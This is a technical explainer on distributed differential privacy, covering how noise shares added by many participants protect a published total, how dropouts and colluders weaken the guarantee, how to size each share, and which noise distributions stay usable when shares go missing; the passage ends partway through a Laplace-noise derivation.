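# Keeping distributed noise private when participants drop out or collude

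## How shared noise protects a total, and how failures weaken it

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person in the data. Organisations usually meet this limit by adding random noise to the statistic before they publish it. In the simplest arrangement, one trusted organisation collects everyone's data, computes the statistic and adds the noise. Distributed noise removes the need for that organisation. Each participant (a person, a phone, a hospital) adds a little noise to its own value. A cryptographic protocol then adds up the noisy values without revealing any of them, and the combined noise in the total protects everyone who contributed.

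In *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues replaced the trusted administrator of a database with the assumption that fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. Google now uses this approach to train the next-word predictions of its Gboard keyboard on masked, noisy contributions from users' phones, as Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) report in their survey *SoK*. But phones lose their connection, and some participants may collude with someone trying to learn other people's data, so the noise protecting people can be less than the designer planned.

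Suppose 1,000 people each have a yes-or-no answer to a question, such as whether they have had a certain illness, and a server that collects their messages will publish the number of yeses. The designers have chosen noise with a variance of 100. They expect that up to 200 people may drop out before the end and that up to 100 may collude by telling an adversary what noise they added.

### The guarantee, and how much noise it takes

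The definition compares two runs of the same procedure, on datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies differential privacy with parameters epsilon (ε) and delta (δ) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With an epsilon of 0.34, e^ε is about 1.4, so no result can be more than about 1.4 times as likely with a given person's data as without it, apart from a small allowance, delta. Dwork and colleagues added delta to relax this limit for unlikely events. A smaller epsilon or delta means stronger privacy. The limit holds even if the adversary knows the answers of the other 999 people, or anything else about the data, as long as the adversary doesn't know the noise.

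"Differ in one person's data" can mean that a person is added or removed, or that their data is replaced with someone else's. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) uses the first meaning. Under the second, its general argument doubles epsilon. For a count of yeses, the choice doesn't matter because either change moves the result by at most 1.

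That largest possible change is the sensitivity of the statistic f:

Δ = max |f(D) − f(D′)|, over all pairs D and D′ that differ in one person.

*Differentially Private Aggregation of Distributed Time-Series with Transformation and Encryption* (Rastogi and Nath, 2010) gives the example of counting users who weigh more than 200 pounds, a query with sensitivity 1. A sum of incomes would need a cap on each income, because one very rich person could otherwise change the sum by any amount.

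The Gaussian mechanism publishes f(D) plus a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The textbook rule, for epsilon and delta between 0 and 1, is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

In the running example, the variance is 100, so σ is 10. With a sensitivity of 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the rule gives an epsilon of about 0.48. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the rule is loose and derived the exact condition, which a computer can solve numerically. For the same noise, the exact condition gives an epsilon of about 0.34. The protection is the same in both cases, but the older rule overstates epsilon. The variance of 100 is the target variance, which is the amount of noise unknown to the adversary that the total must contain to meet the chosen epsilon and delta.

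### Three places to add the noise

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats central, local and distributed noise as three trust models, which differ in who may see the raw data.

With central noise, the server sees every answer and adds noise once, with a standard deviation of 10. If 400 people said yes, the published figure falls between 380 and 420 about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But everyone has to trust the server with a list of who has been ill.

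With local noise, nobody has to trust the server, because each person adds the full amount, variance 100, before sending anything. The variances of independent noises add up, so the total for 1,000 people has a variance of 100,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. A true count of 400 could easily come out as 900 or −100. For a single yes-or-no answer, randomised response, in which each person flips the answer with a fixed probability, is more accurate than Gaussian noise, but at an epsilon of 0.34 it still leaves a standard deviation of about 93. The main problem is that the error grows with the number of people. For counts, Capano and colleagues put the error of local noise at the order of √n for n people, while the error of central noise stays constant. They also cite a local telemetry system at Google that failed to detect a common signal among a million users, despite billions of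 reports.

Distributed noise aims at the accuracy of the first arrangement with little of its trust. Each of the 1,000 people adds a noise share with a variance of only 0.1. The shares sum to a variance of 100, and the total is exactly as noisy as if a trusted server had added the noise. Gaussian shares also sum to a Gaussian, so the formula above still applies. (Protocols that compute with whole numbers need other noise, and some kinds do not add up so neatly.)

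One participant's share of the noise is too small to hide their answer, since its standard deviation is about 0.32 and the answer is 0 or 1. If the server could read one person's message and guessed "yes" whenever the number exceeded 0.5, it would be right about 94% of the time. With noise of standard deviation 10, the same guess would be right about 52% of the time. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, the epsilon of a lone share is about 18, which allows a result to be tens of millions of times as likely under one answer as under the other. Kairouz and colleagues likewise note that each participant typically adds too little noise for a meaningful local guarantee, and that the noise becomes sufficient only after aggregation. The server must therefore never see individual messages.

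### Adding up messages that the server cannot read

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of the participants' values but not the individual values. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version for federated learning, which trains one shared model on data that stay on people's own devices. The design starts with every two participants agreeing on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to her value and the other subtracts it from his, so the masks cancel in the sum.

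An example with three participants is enough to show how shared noise protects a total. All arithmetic wraps around after 99, so 120 counts as 20.

| Participant | Answer | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | +37 (with Ben), +82 (with Chloe) | 20 |
| Ben | 0 | −37 (with Ana), +15 (with Chloe) | 78 |
| Chloe | 1 | −82 (with Ana), −15 (with Ben) | 4 |

The server adds 20, 78 and 4, gets 102, and reads it as 2, the correct number of yeses. Ana's 20 reveals nothing about her answer, because a yes and a no could each have produced it with equally likely masks. The scheme depends on everyone finishing. If Chloe disappears after the three have agreed on their masks, the server gets 20 + 78 = 98, but the true sum for Ana and Ben is 1. The extra 97 comes from masks that Chloe's message would have cancelled, and the server needs a separate recovery step to remove it.

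Masks alone do not make the total safe to publish. Suppose Ben tells the server that he said no. The mask between Ana and Chloe still hides their messages, but the total is 2 and Ben contributed 0, so both women must have said yes. Participants therefore add noise to their values before masking them. If Ana's noise is +1, Ben's is −2 and Chloe's is 0, the masks cancel as before, and the server gets 1 instead of the true count of 2. Noise this small still protects three people badly. If 1,000 people each add noise of variance 0.1, the same construction hides the individual shares of noise and releases only the sum, whose noise has variance 100.

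The definition of differential privacy puts no limit on the adversary's computing power. Masks would meet that standard if each pair of people chose them truly at random and exchanged them in perfect secrecy, but this takes a lot of communication when the data are long lists of numbers. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues instead have each pair derive a short secret from public keys and expand it into a mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from random numbers. An adversary with unlimited computing power could recover the secrets and remove the masks, leaving each message protected only by its tiny share of the noise. The guarantee is therefore computational, meaning that it holds against adversaries with realistic computing power. Capano and colleagues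 account for this by adding the chance of breaking the cryptography to delta, so delta cannot be exactly zero. That chance is typically 2^−128, which makes no practical difference to a delta of one in 100,000.

### Lost noise and known noise

A dropout is a participant whom the server expected but whose data and noise never reach the total. If 200 of the 1,000 people drop out, the total covers 800 people and carries a noise variance of 80. The published count for those 800 is slightly more accurate than planned, and nothing about it looks wrong.

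A colluder still sends data and noise, and the noise stays in the output, but the adversary knows it and can subtract it. For example, the server received a total of 1. If Ben reveals his answer (0) and his noise (−2), the server subtracts both and gets 3, which is Ana's and Chloe's two yeses plus their combined noise of +1. Only that remaining noise protects their answers. The harm comes from Ben revealing his noise, since the definition already allows for an adversary who knows his answer.

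With 100 colluders in the running example and no dropouts, the noise in the output still has a variance of 100, which gives full protection against a newspaper reader, who sees only the output. Someone who knows the colluders' noise values can subtract them, which leaves a variance of 90.

A designer has to assume that the participants who drop out and those who collude are different people, so the two losses add up. Only honest survivors, the participants who neither drop out nor collude, count towards the privacy guarantee. If each of the 1,000 − 200 − 100 = 700 honest survivors adds noise with a variance of 0.1, their total variance is 70 out of the required 100, which gives a standard deviation of 8.37.

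| What happens | Variance in the output | Variance the adversary cannot subtract | Standard deviation that protects | Epsilon by the textbook rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fails | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 200 drop out | 80 | 80 | 8.94 | 0.54 |
| 100 collude | 100 | 90 | 9.49 | 0.51 |
| Both | 80 | 70 | 8.37 | 0.58 |

In the textbook rule, epsilon is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so losing 30% of the variance raises epsilon by about 20%, from 0.48 to 0.58. Under Balle and Wang's exact condition, it rises from about 0.34 to 0.41. This means one person's answer could make a result up to 1.4 times as likely before the failures and about 1.5 times as likely after them, with a delta of 0.00001 in both cases. If a designer instead holds epsilon at 0.34, delta rises roughly ninefold, to about 0.00009, so reporting only epsilon can hide most of the loss of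 privacy.

The loss of privacy is gradual because each failure removes only one share of the noise. Kairouz and colleagues say their guarantee degrades gracefully with the fraction of malicious or missing participants. They contrast it with an earlier design in which all participants hold the same secret random seed and use it to generate a single noise value, so one curious participant can subtract all the noise and break the guarantee completely. Still, if the designers promised an epsilon of 0.34, a release with 700 honest survivors does not meet that target. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists as a practical problem of distributed noise that dropouts may leave too little noise to meet the epsilon target, unless every share was larger from the start.

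Each participant also knows at least their own noise and can subtract it from the total. *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017) therefore requires the other participants' noise to be enough for privacy, even if nobody colludes. When 1,000 people share the noise equally, each person's share is 0.1 of a total variance of 100, which hardly matters. With only three hospitals, each can remove a third of the variance.

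Dropouts are also easier to detect than collusion. An honest server knows which messages arrived, so it can count the dropouts and, in some protocols, correct the noise afterwards. Nobody can count the colluders, because they follow every step of the protocol, their messages look like all the others, and the output has the right variance. A designer can only assume a number in advance. Rastogi and Nath fix a lower bound on the number of honest users before anyone chooses the noise parameters. If fewer users are honest than the bound assumes, nobody can tell from the published total.

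## Deciding how many failures to allow for and sizing each share

Participants add their noise before anyone knows who will drop out or collude, so the designer has to choose in advance how many dropouts, s, and colluders, t, to allow for among the n participants. The designer can usually estimate s from a server's records of how many phones dropped out of similar collections. There is no such record of collusion, so the choice of t has to rest on an argument about who the adversary is and what it can do.

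### What the adversary can do

The choice of t depends first on whether the server colludes. If the server is honest and keeps the total secret, colluding participants have nothing to subtract their noise from, and t could be zero. Few designs can rely on that. In the running example, the server publishes the count, so any 100 people who pool their noise values can subtract them from it without the server's help.

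A server may also break the protocol's rules. Cryptographers call a server honest-but-curious if it follows every step but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, and malicious if it may do anything. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a malicious server can falsely declare any honest participant missing, in any round, and can send different participants different lists of who remains. With shares of a fixed size, each honest participant the server drops takes one share of noise out of the total. The participants therefore have to enforce s themselves, by refusing to help unmask the total when fewer than n − s people remain on the list.

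In protocols that remove surplus noise after counting the dropouts, a server that reports too few dropouts can remove too much noise. *Dordis* (2022) describes one such protocol and calculates that, in the worst case, only 40% of the target noise remains when the protocol tolerates the loss of 60% of the participants. To counter this, it lets participants check the announced list against signatures.

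A server can also abuse its power to choose who takes part. Federated learning systems usually pick a few hundred devices per training round from a very large population. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Lotto*, give the example of 100,000 devices of which 99% are honest. A server that knows which 1,000 are dishonest can fill a whole round with them, apart from the person it is spying on.

A server that can invent participants doesn't need to recruit real ones to collude with it. According to *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), a server can always give itself a majority by registering fake participants, and only a trusted third party can stop it. The paper concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary. That seems too strong, since the argument concerns a fully malicious server and leaves the protection against a curious one intact. Still, protocols with otherwise strong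 guarantees remain open to this attack. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) allows the server and its allies to deviate from the protocol arbitrarily, but assumes that the server isn't simulating participants. Fake participants weaken distributed noise because they contribute no useful noise and inflate n, which each real participant uses to work out how small its share may be.

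The point at which the adversary picks its colluders can also matter. Many security proofs assume a static adversary, whose colluders are fixed from the start, but an adaptive adversary can recruit them during the protocol. If a fixed group of people add equal, independent shares of noise, the timing makes little difference to the noise, because the total doesn't reveal whose share was large. Recruiting 100 people after seeing the total therefore works no better than naming them beforehand. The timing matters much more when the group is drawn at random from a larger population. Someone who can bribe 1,000 people out of 100,000 after the draw can bribe an entire cohort of 1,000. Devices that delete their noise value as soon as they have sent their message at least shorten the time in which a bribe is useful.

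Finally, t depends on who sees the output, because anyone who sees it can subtract their own noise. In federated learning, every participant normally receives the updated model. *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the noise therefore has to suffice without one participant's share, which means t must be at least 1. A design that ignores this has t = 0. *DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025), a protocol that lets organisations vote, with noise, on the settings for a shared training run, divides the target by exactly n. It treats everyone as honest-but-curious, with the adversary on the server's side. With the 250 participants in its simulations, one curious participant can remove 0.4% of the variance, which is negligible. If 25 of them gave their noise values to the server, it could remove 10%, and epsilon would rise by about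 5%.

### The guarantee against a coalition

The definition of differential privacy needs two changes to cover colluders. First, the two datasets it compares should differ in an honest person's data, because colluders have given their own data away. Second, the adversary should be assumed to see the colluders' noise as well as the output. Murakami, Sei and Eriguchi define privacy against collusion this way in *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025). Their definition is for shuffle protocols, in which an intermediary mixes everyone's messages so that the recipient can't tell who sent which.

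Carried over to distributed noise, the guarantee reads as follows. For every coalition C of at most t participants, every set of at most s dropouts, every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in the data of one person outside C, and every set S of possible views,

Pr[View_C(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[View_C(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The view consists of the noisy total, the data and noise of everyone in C, and the list of people who dropped out. If the server is part of the coalition, the view also contains the masked messages, but these reveal nothing more to an adversary with realistic computing power.

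The guarantee must hold for every coalition up to the allowed size because the designer doesn't know which participants will collude. Murakami and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that epsilon must not rise for a coalition of any size. Shuffle protocols in which people add their own noise can't meet it, and distributed noise can only if everyone adds the full amount, so a fixed t is the compromise.

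Including the list of dropouts in the view assumes that whether someone drops out does not depend on their answer. If people in hospital are more likely to lose their connection, a person's absence from a survey about illness is a clue to their answer, and adding noise to the total does not hide that absence.

### Sizing each share

Call participant i's data x_i and its noise z_i. The total is the sum of x_i + z_i over everyone who stayed. The adversary subtracts the data and noise of its colluders. It may also know the data of every honest person except the victim, since differential privacy allows for that, and it subtracts those too. It is left with

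x_victim + (the sum of z_i over the honest survivors).

The number of honest survivors is smallest when no colluder drops out, and is then n − t − s. The victim is one of them, so the victim's own noise counts. If every share has variance v, the remaining noise has a variance of at least (n − t − s) · v. For this to reach the target variance σ², each share needs

v ≥ σ² / (n − t − s).

Capano and colleagues give the same rule, first with a denominator of n − t to account for colluders alone, then with dropouts subtracted as well. The rule relies on Gaussian noise because a sum of Gaussian shares is still Gaussian however many are missing. Not all other kinds of noise have this property.

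In the running example the denominator is 1,000 − 100 − 200 = 700, so each share needs a variance of 100/700, or about 0.143, instead of the 0.1 given by dividing by all 1,000 participants. If 200 people drop out and 100 others collude, the noise that remains unknown to the adversary has a variance of exactly 100. If nobody fails, allowing for failures still makes the published count less accurate, because the total noise has a variance of 143 and a standard deviation of 11.95, about 20% more than the target of 10.

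| Failures allowed for (t + s) | Honest survivors, at least | Variance of each share | Total variance if nobody fails | Standard deviation | Compared with no budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 100 | 10.0 | – |
| 100 | 900 | 0.111 | 111 | 10.5 | 5% more |
| 200 | 800 | 0.125 | 125 | 11.2 | 12% more |
| 300 | 700 | 0.143 | 143 | 11.95 | 20% more |
| 500 | 500 | 0.200 | 200 | 14.1 | 41% more |
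| 750 | 250 | 0.400 | 400 | 20.0 | 2 times |
| 900 | 100 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 3.2 times |
| 990 | 10 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 999 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 316 | 32 times |

In the bottom row t is n − 1 and s is zero, so each participant adds the full target variance, which is local noise. The rest of the table is kinder than one might expect. The standard deviation grows with the square root of n/(n − t − s), so the error doubles only when the designer allows for three quarters of the participants to fail. Going from 300 failures to 500 raises the standard deviation by about two people in a count of several hundred. Since nobody can measure t, I-know-better precision about it isn't worth much, and a designer who is torn between 100 and 300 colluders can usually afford the larger number. (The 2006 design of Dwork and colleagues, with up to a third of the participants faulty, enlarges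 every share by half, which is what the formula gives.)

The rule also covers participants who add no noise but claim that they did. The adversary could have subtracted a colluder's noise, so leaving it out does not further reduce honest participants' privacy. The missing noise does lower the variance that an outside reader faces, but not below the target as long as failures don't exceed the number allowed for.

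Sedimo, Lashua and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed HDMM*, apply the same reasoning to large sets of statistical queries, such as census tables. They assume a static adversary who controls the server and a fraction θ of the participants. The variance of each participant's share is the target variance divided by (1 − θ)n, which is the rule above with t = θn. The formula has no separate term for dropouts, so any expected dropouts would have to be included in θ, making it 0.3 in the running example. Each participant calculates the queries' sensitivity itself, so a malicious server cannot shrink the noise by announcing a false value.

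Implementers should take the formula from the protocol's pseudocode or privacy theorem, because the explanatory text has a misprint that puts θ in the numerator. With θ = 0.1, a participant who followed the text would add 0.1 times the naive share instead of the correct 1.11 times, so the total would have about an eleventh of the noise it needs.

Sedimo and colleagues measured the error with 1,000 simulated participants on a census workload and a standard dataset of adults' incomes, for θ between 0 and 0.3. The error matched that of central noise at θ = 0, then rose slowly. At θ = 0.3, where the formula gives an increase of about 20%, it was still within a small constant factor of the central-noise error. Local noise had roughly ten times the error of their protocol at θ = 0.05.

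### From a large population to a random cohort

An organisation may make an assumption about all its users, for example that an adversary controls no more than 10% of a million accounts, but the share formula needs a corresponding number for the 1,000 users who take part in a particular release. If those users are selected truly at random, the organisation can calculate that number using probability theory.

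The number of colluders in a random cohort, T, follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. For a large population it is nearly binomial, with mean θn and standard deviation √(nθ(1 − θ)). With θ = 0.1 and n = 1,000 the mean is 100 and the standard deviation about 9.5. Setting t = 100 would be a mistake, because nearly half of all cohorts contain more colluders than that. The designer instead picks a small probability δ′ and the smallest t for which

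Pr[T > t] ≤ δ′.

The guarantee then holds with epsilon unchanged and delta raised to δ + δ′. To see why, split the cases. In a cohort with at most t colluders, the original guarantee applies. In any other cohort the designer assumes the worst, that the adversary learns everything, and this happens with probability at most δ′ whatever anybody's data are. Adding the two cases gives

Pr[View(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[View(D′) ∈ S] + δ + δ′.

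For a δ of 0.00001, a sensible δ′ is a tenth of that, or one in a million. Allowing for 150 colluders in the cohort of 1,000 meets this target. If the design also allows for 200 dropouts, each share needs a variance of 100/650, or 0.154, and the standard deviation of the total noise when nobody fails is 12.4 instead of 11.95. This small increase in noise lets the design rely on a guess about the whole population instead of one about 1,000 particular people.

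At the same 10% rate and the same δ′, a cohort of 100 must allow for 27 failures, while one of 10,000 must allow for about 1,150. The proportion falls from 27% to 15% to 11.5% as the cohort grows, because the fraction of participants that fail varies less in a larger cohort. A system that runs many rounds must also add up δ′ over all of them. At one in a million per round, 1,000 rounds give a total of 0.001, far more than the delta in the example.

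Calculations from the population rate don't apply if the server rigs the selection of participants, because it can then raise the chance of an unusually corrupt cohort. Jiang and colleagues have the devices, rather than the server, determine who takes part. Each device feeds its secret key and a public value into a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number that determines whether the device participates, and a proof that the device computed the number correctly. Other participants check the proofs. The proportion of colluders in the cohort then stays close to the proportion in the population, and each training round takes less than 10% longer.

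Some systems prefer devices that are fast or have useful data, though these qualities are hard to verify. For such systems, Jiang and colleagues let the server exclude a small fraction of the population as unsuitable and draw at random from the rest. A dishonest server can use the exclusions to remove only a few honest devices, so its advantage stays small. The scheme needs a registry that ties every key to a real participant. Random selection limits the share of fakes in a cohort to their share of the population, but without the registry the server could make that share large by adding fakes.

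### When more people fail than the budget allows

With Gaussian shares, exceeding the budget weakens the guarantee gradually. If h honest survivors remain instead of the planned n − t − s, then at the same delta the textbook rule gives

ε_actual = ε · √((n − t − s) / h).

If 400 people in the running example collude instead of 100, and 200 drop out as expected, the noise from the 400 honest survivors has a total variance of 57. Epsilon rises from 0.48 to 0.64 under the textbook rule, and from 0.34 to 0.46 under Balle and Wang's exact condition. If the organisation still reports an epsilon of 0.34, the corresponding delta is about 0.00025, roughly 25 times what it promised.

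Missing noise can weaken privacy more in machine learning, where epsilon is often larger and the noise has to protect many rounds. Jiang and colleagues simulated 700 devices training an image classifier for 50 rounds, with 70 devices in each round and equal noise shares without any failure budget. When 40% of the participants added no noise, a planned epsilon of 6 became 11.8. The square-root formula would have predicted 7.7, because it comes from a rule for a single release with epsilon below 1 and understates the increase outside that range.

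The secure aggregation protocol can also fail if too many participants collude with the server. In the common design, each participant splits two secrets among the others. The server may collect the pieces of one secret for people who dropped out, and of the other for people who stayed. A malicious server with enough colluders can collect both of Ana's secrets by telling some honest participants that she has left and others that she is still there. If recovering a secret takes k pieces, Jiang and colleagues show that 2k − n colluders are enough, which is 200 when n = 1,000 and k = 600. The server can then read Ana's own message, protected only by her share of the noise. For a share with variance 0.143, the exact condition gives an epsilon of about 14, so a designer has to check t against the 2k − n limit as well as against the noise.

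Published epsilons sometimes jump under collusion because of a limit in the proof rather than an equally large loss of privacy. In a shuffle-model example from Murakami and colleagues, 100,000 colluders among a million users raise epsilon from 1.1 to 8.3. The theorem behind the lower figure holds only if each user's own noise is strong enough relative to the number of users. The example just meets this condition with a million users and just misses it with the 900,000 who don't collude, so the guarantee falls back to what each user's noise gives alone. The theorem's formula would still give about 1.1 for 900,000 users, so the jump in the provable guarantee doesn't show that an adversary learns that much more.

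After a release, the server can count who stayed and recompute epsilon, but only for the number of colluders, t, that the designer assumed. If 300 people dropped out instead of 200, and the assumption of 100 colluders still holds, the noise from the remaining 600 honest participants has a total variance of 86 and the exact epsilon is 0.37. Publishing that epsilon is honest, and it lets the organisation account correctly for these people's privacy loss when it plans further releases. It doesn't reverse the loss, because the adversary already has the total with too little noise and will still have it if a noisier version is published later. The check therefore has to happen before the masks are removed, while participants can still refuse.

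### What larger shares do to accuracy

For a count, the table of standard deviations fully describes how much the noise affects accuracy. The effect on a trained model is harder to predict, because the noise enters thousands of small steps and some of it averages out. Capano and colleagues tested how much collusion a training run can allow for before the larger shares make the model too inaccurate. They trained a neural network on EMNIST, a collection of about 814,000 handwritten characters, with epsilon set to 1. Each of 100 simulated servers added a share of the noise. They enlarged the shares to allow for a rising number of colluders and averaged the accuracy over 10 runs.

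| Colluders allowed for, out of 100 | Standard deviation of the noise, compared with none | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | baseline |
| 25 | 1.15 times | stable |
| 33 | 1.2 times | stable |
| 50 | 1.4 times | stable |
| 67 | 1.7 times | stable |
| 75 | 2 times | stable |
| 99 | 10 times | about 10 points lower |

Capano and colleagues report that accuracy stays stable up to 90 colluders, when the noise has roughly tripled, and suggest that the noise leaves the direction of the training steps largely intact. However, they list no tested thresholds between 75 and 99, so the point at which accuracy starts to fall is less certain than they report. They also used the best accuracy from the last five passes through the data in each run, which probably overstates the accuracy of the noisier runs a little.

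Allowing for collusion may not have such small drawbacks in every setting. In the same paper's second experiment, also with 100 contributors, the noise comes from the participants in federated learning. The percentages are accuracies in recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

| Noise | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 3 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added once to the total | 87.1 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
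| Shares that allow for 50 colluders | 80.0 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Shares that allow for 99 colluders | 15.2 | 47.5 | 72.7 |
| Local noise | 39.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 |

At an epsilon of 1, allowing for 99 colluders lowers accuracy by 72 percentage points here, compared with about 10 in the EMNIST experiment. The experiments use different models, data and training methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. One plausible reason is that the servers in the first experiment train on everyone's pooled (and encrypted) data, while federated learning averages updates that each come from only 60 images. The shares for 99 colluders also do worse than local noise at the two smaller epsilons. The share formula alone doesn't explain this, since both methods add the full amount of noise per person, and at an epsilon of 8 the order is reversed.

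The loss of accuracy is much smaller when few parties add the noise. With two servers, one of which may collude, accuracy on the digits fell from 95.6% to 95.4% at an epsilon of 1. The formula doubles the total variance in that case, but multiplies it by 100 when 99 of 100 parties may collude.

### What Google and Apple assume

Google's post *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how the company uses distributed noise and secure aggregation to train Smart Text Selection, the Android feature that guesses which text a user wants to select. The stated guarantee assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol and doesn't invent participants. Hartmann and Kairouz write that a fully malicious server might get around the guarantee by manipulating the exchange of public keys or by adding enough fake participants that leave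 out their noise. The post gives no figure for t or s.

Epsilon in that system is "in the hundreds", which gives almost no formal privacy guarantee. Hartmann and Kairouz defend it by measuring how well the model had memorised planted examples. Even small amounts of noise cut memorisation by more than half. This is evidence about one kind of attack on the finished model, but it provides little evidence about what a coalition could extract from a single round's total, where subtracting the colluders' noise would weaken the guarantee further.

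Capano and colleagues mention that Apple uses differential privacy with secure aggregation to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly at Apple, proposes an architecture with different assumptions from Google's. Each device splits its data into pieces for two or more servers, and privacy requires at least one of those servers to be honest. Each device sends only one message, so it can't drop out halfway through.

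The proposal also has devices decide at random whether to contribute, and an anonymising network hides which ones did, so the servers can't assemble a cohort around a victim. Each device must show that it is genuine through an anonymous, rate-limited credential. Hiding the cohort also strengthens privacy, because an adversary who can't tell whether someone took part learns less from the result. For typical settings, Talwar and colleagues estimate that this lowers epsilon from about 100 to about 1.

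Most of the trust thus moves from the participants to the organisations that run the servers, the anonymising network and the credentials. If all the servers collude, they can recombine the pieces and read every contribution, and only the anonymising network still hides who made each one.

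## Choosing noise that still works when shares are missing

The formula for sizing shares relies on Gaussian noise staying Gaussian when shares are missing. A designer may want another kind of noise because secure aggregation adds whole numbers and Gaussian noise is continuous, or because Laplace noise, the other standard choice, gives a guarantee with a delta of zero. Most other kinds of noise don't keep their distribution when shares are missing, so the designer has to know what distribution each one has when, for example, 300 of 1,000 shares are missing.

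### Which distributions can be split

Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Infinitely Divisible Noise for Differential Privacy*, call a distribution infinitely divisible if, for every whole number n, it can be produced by adding n independent draws from some other distribution. Those draws are the noise shares. If the shares also belong to the same family as the total, the family is closed under summation, so the designer still knows the distribution of the total noise when participants drop out or join.

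Coin flips can't be split this freely. The number of heads in 400 fair flips has a variance of 100, and 400 people could produce it with one flip each. But nobody can make half a flip, so 1,000 people can't share the same noise equally. They could each flip a biased coin, but this gives a different distribution, which needs its own privacy analysis. Harrison and Manurangsi note that such analyses often hold only when n is large enough. Capano and colleagues say they know of no modern method for adding up the privacy loss of binomial noise over many releases, so designers may use more noise than they need.

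To compare the other candidates, let d be the number of shares that make up the full noise and h the number of honest survivors. Dividing the noise among everyone gives d = 1,000, while the n − t − s rule gives d = 700. The adversary faces h shares, so the noise is sufficient as long as h is at least d.

### Gaussian and Skellam noise

In this notation, each Gaussian share has variance σ²/d, and the h shares that the adversary doesn't know have a total variance of σ²h/d.

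Skellam noise works the same way but takes only whole-number values. It is the difference between two independent Poisson counts, which are counts of random events in a fixed period, such as calls to a switchboard in an hour. The sum of independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so adding independent Skellam shares gives Skellam noise. Each participant draws two Poisson numbers with mean σ²/(2d) and subtracts one from the other. If h shares remain, their sum is Skellam noise with variance σ²h/d, as in the Gaussian case.

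In the running example, with d = 700, each Poisson number has a mean of 1/14. About 87% of participants therefore draw a noise value of zero and mask their true answer without adding noise to it. This is safe because the server sees only the total, and the other 13% add enough noise to protect everyone.

Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu (2021), in *The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, found that Skellam noise offers the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy as Gaussian noise, even when participants round their values coarsely. According to Capano and colleagues, 16 bits per number are enough to match continuous Gaussian noise. Skellam noise is also easy to sample because standard software can draw Poisson numbers. The exact Gaussian formula for epsilon doesn't apply to Skellam noise, so a designer has to calculate the privacy loss numerically or use Agarwal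 and colleagues' bound.

### Laplace noise and its gamma shares

Laplace noise has the density

f(x) = e^(−|x|/b) / (2b),

which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. The scale b sets its width, and its variance is 2b². If one person's data move the true result by Δ, the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Epsilon is therefore Δ/b, and delta is zero, apart from the tiny chance of breaking the cryptography. Privacy researchers call a guarantee with a delta of zero pure differential privacy.

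For a single count, Laplace noise gives stronger privacy than Gaussian noise of the same variance. A variance of 100 gives an epsilon of 0.14 with Laplace noise, compared with an epsilon of 0.34 and a delta of 0.00001 with Gaussian noise. To reach an epsilon of 0.34, Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of only 4.2 instead of 10. This advantage disappears when one person can affect many numbers, because Laplace noise has to grow with the sum of the changes that person can cause, while Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of the sum of their squares. At these settings, Gaussian noise is already smaller if a person can affect six counts by 1 each. Model training involves many thousands of numbers, so Gaussian-like noise is most common there.

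To split Laplace noise, a designer can use the gamma distribution, whose density for positive x is

g(x) = x^(k−1) · e^(−x/b) / (Γ(k) · b^k).

The number k is the shape, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding independent gamma variables with the same scale gives a gamma variable whose shape is the sum of their shapes. A gamma variable of shape 1 is an exponential variable, and the difference between two of those is Laplace noise. Each participant therefore draws two gamma variables of shape 1/d and subtracts one from the other.

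If h shares remain, their sum is the difference between two gamma variables of shape k = h/d. Its variance is 2kb², so 30% fewer shares mean 30% less variance, as with the Gaussian. But the noise is no longer Laplace. When k is below 1, the density has a sharper peak at zero, so the noise is more often close to zero.

The height of the peak follows from the gamma density. The difference is zero when the two gamma variables are equal, so its density there is

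f(0) = ∫ g(x)² dx.

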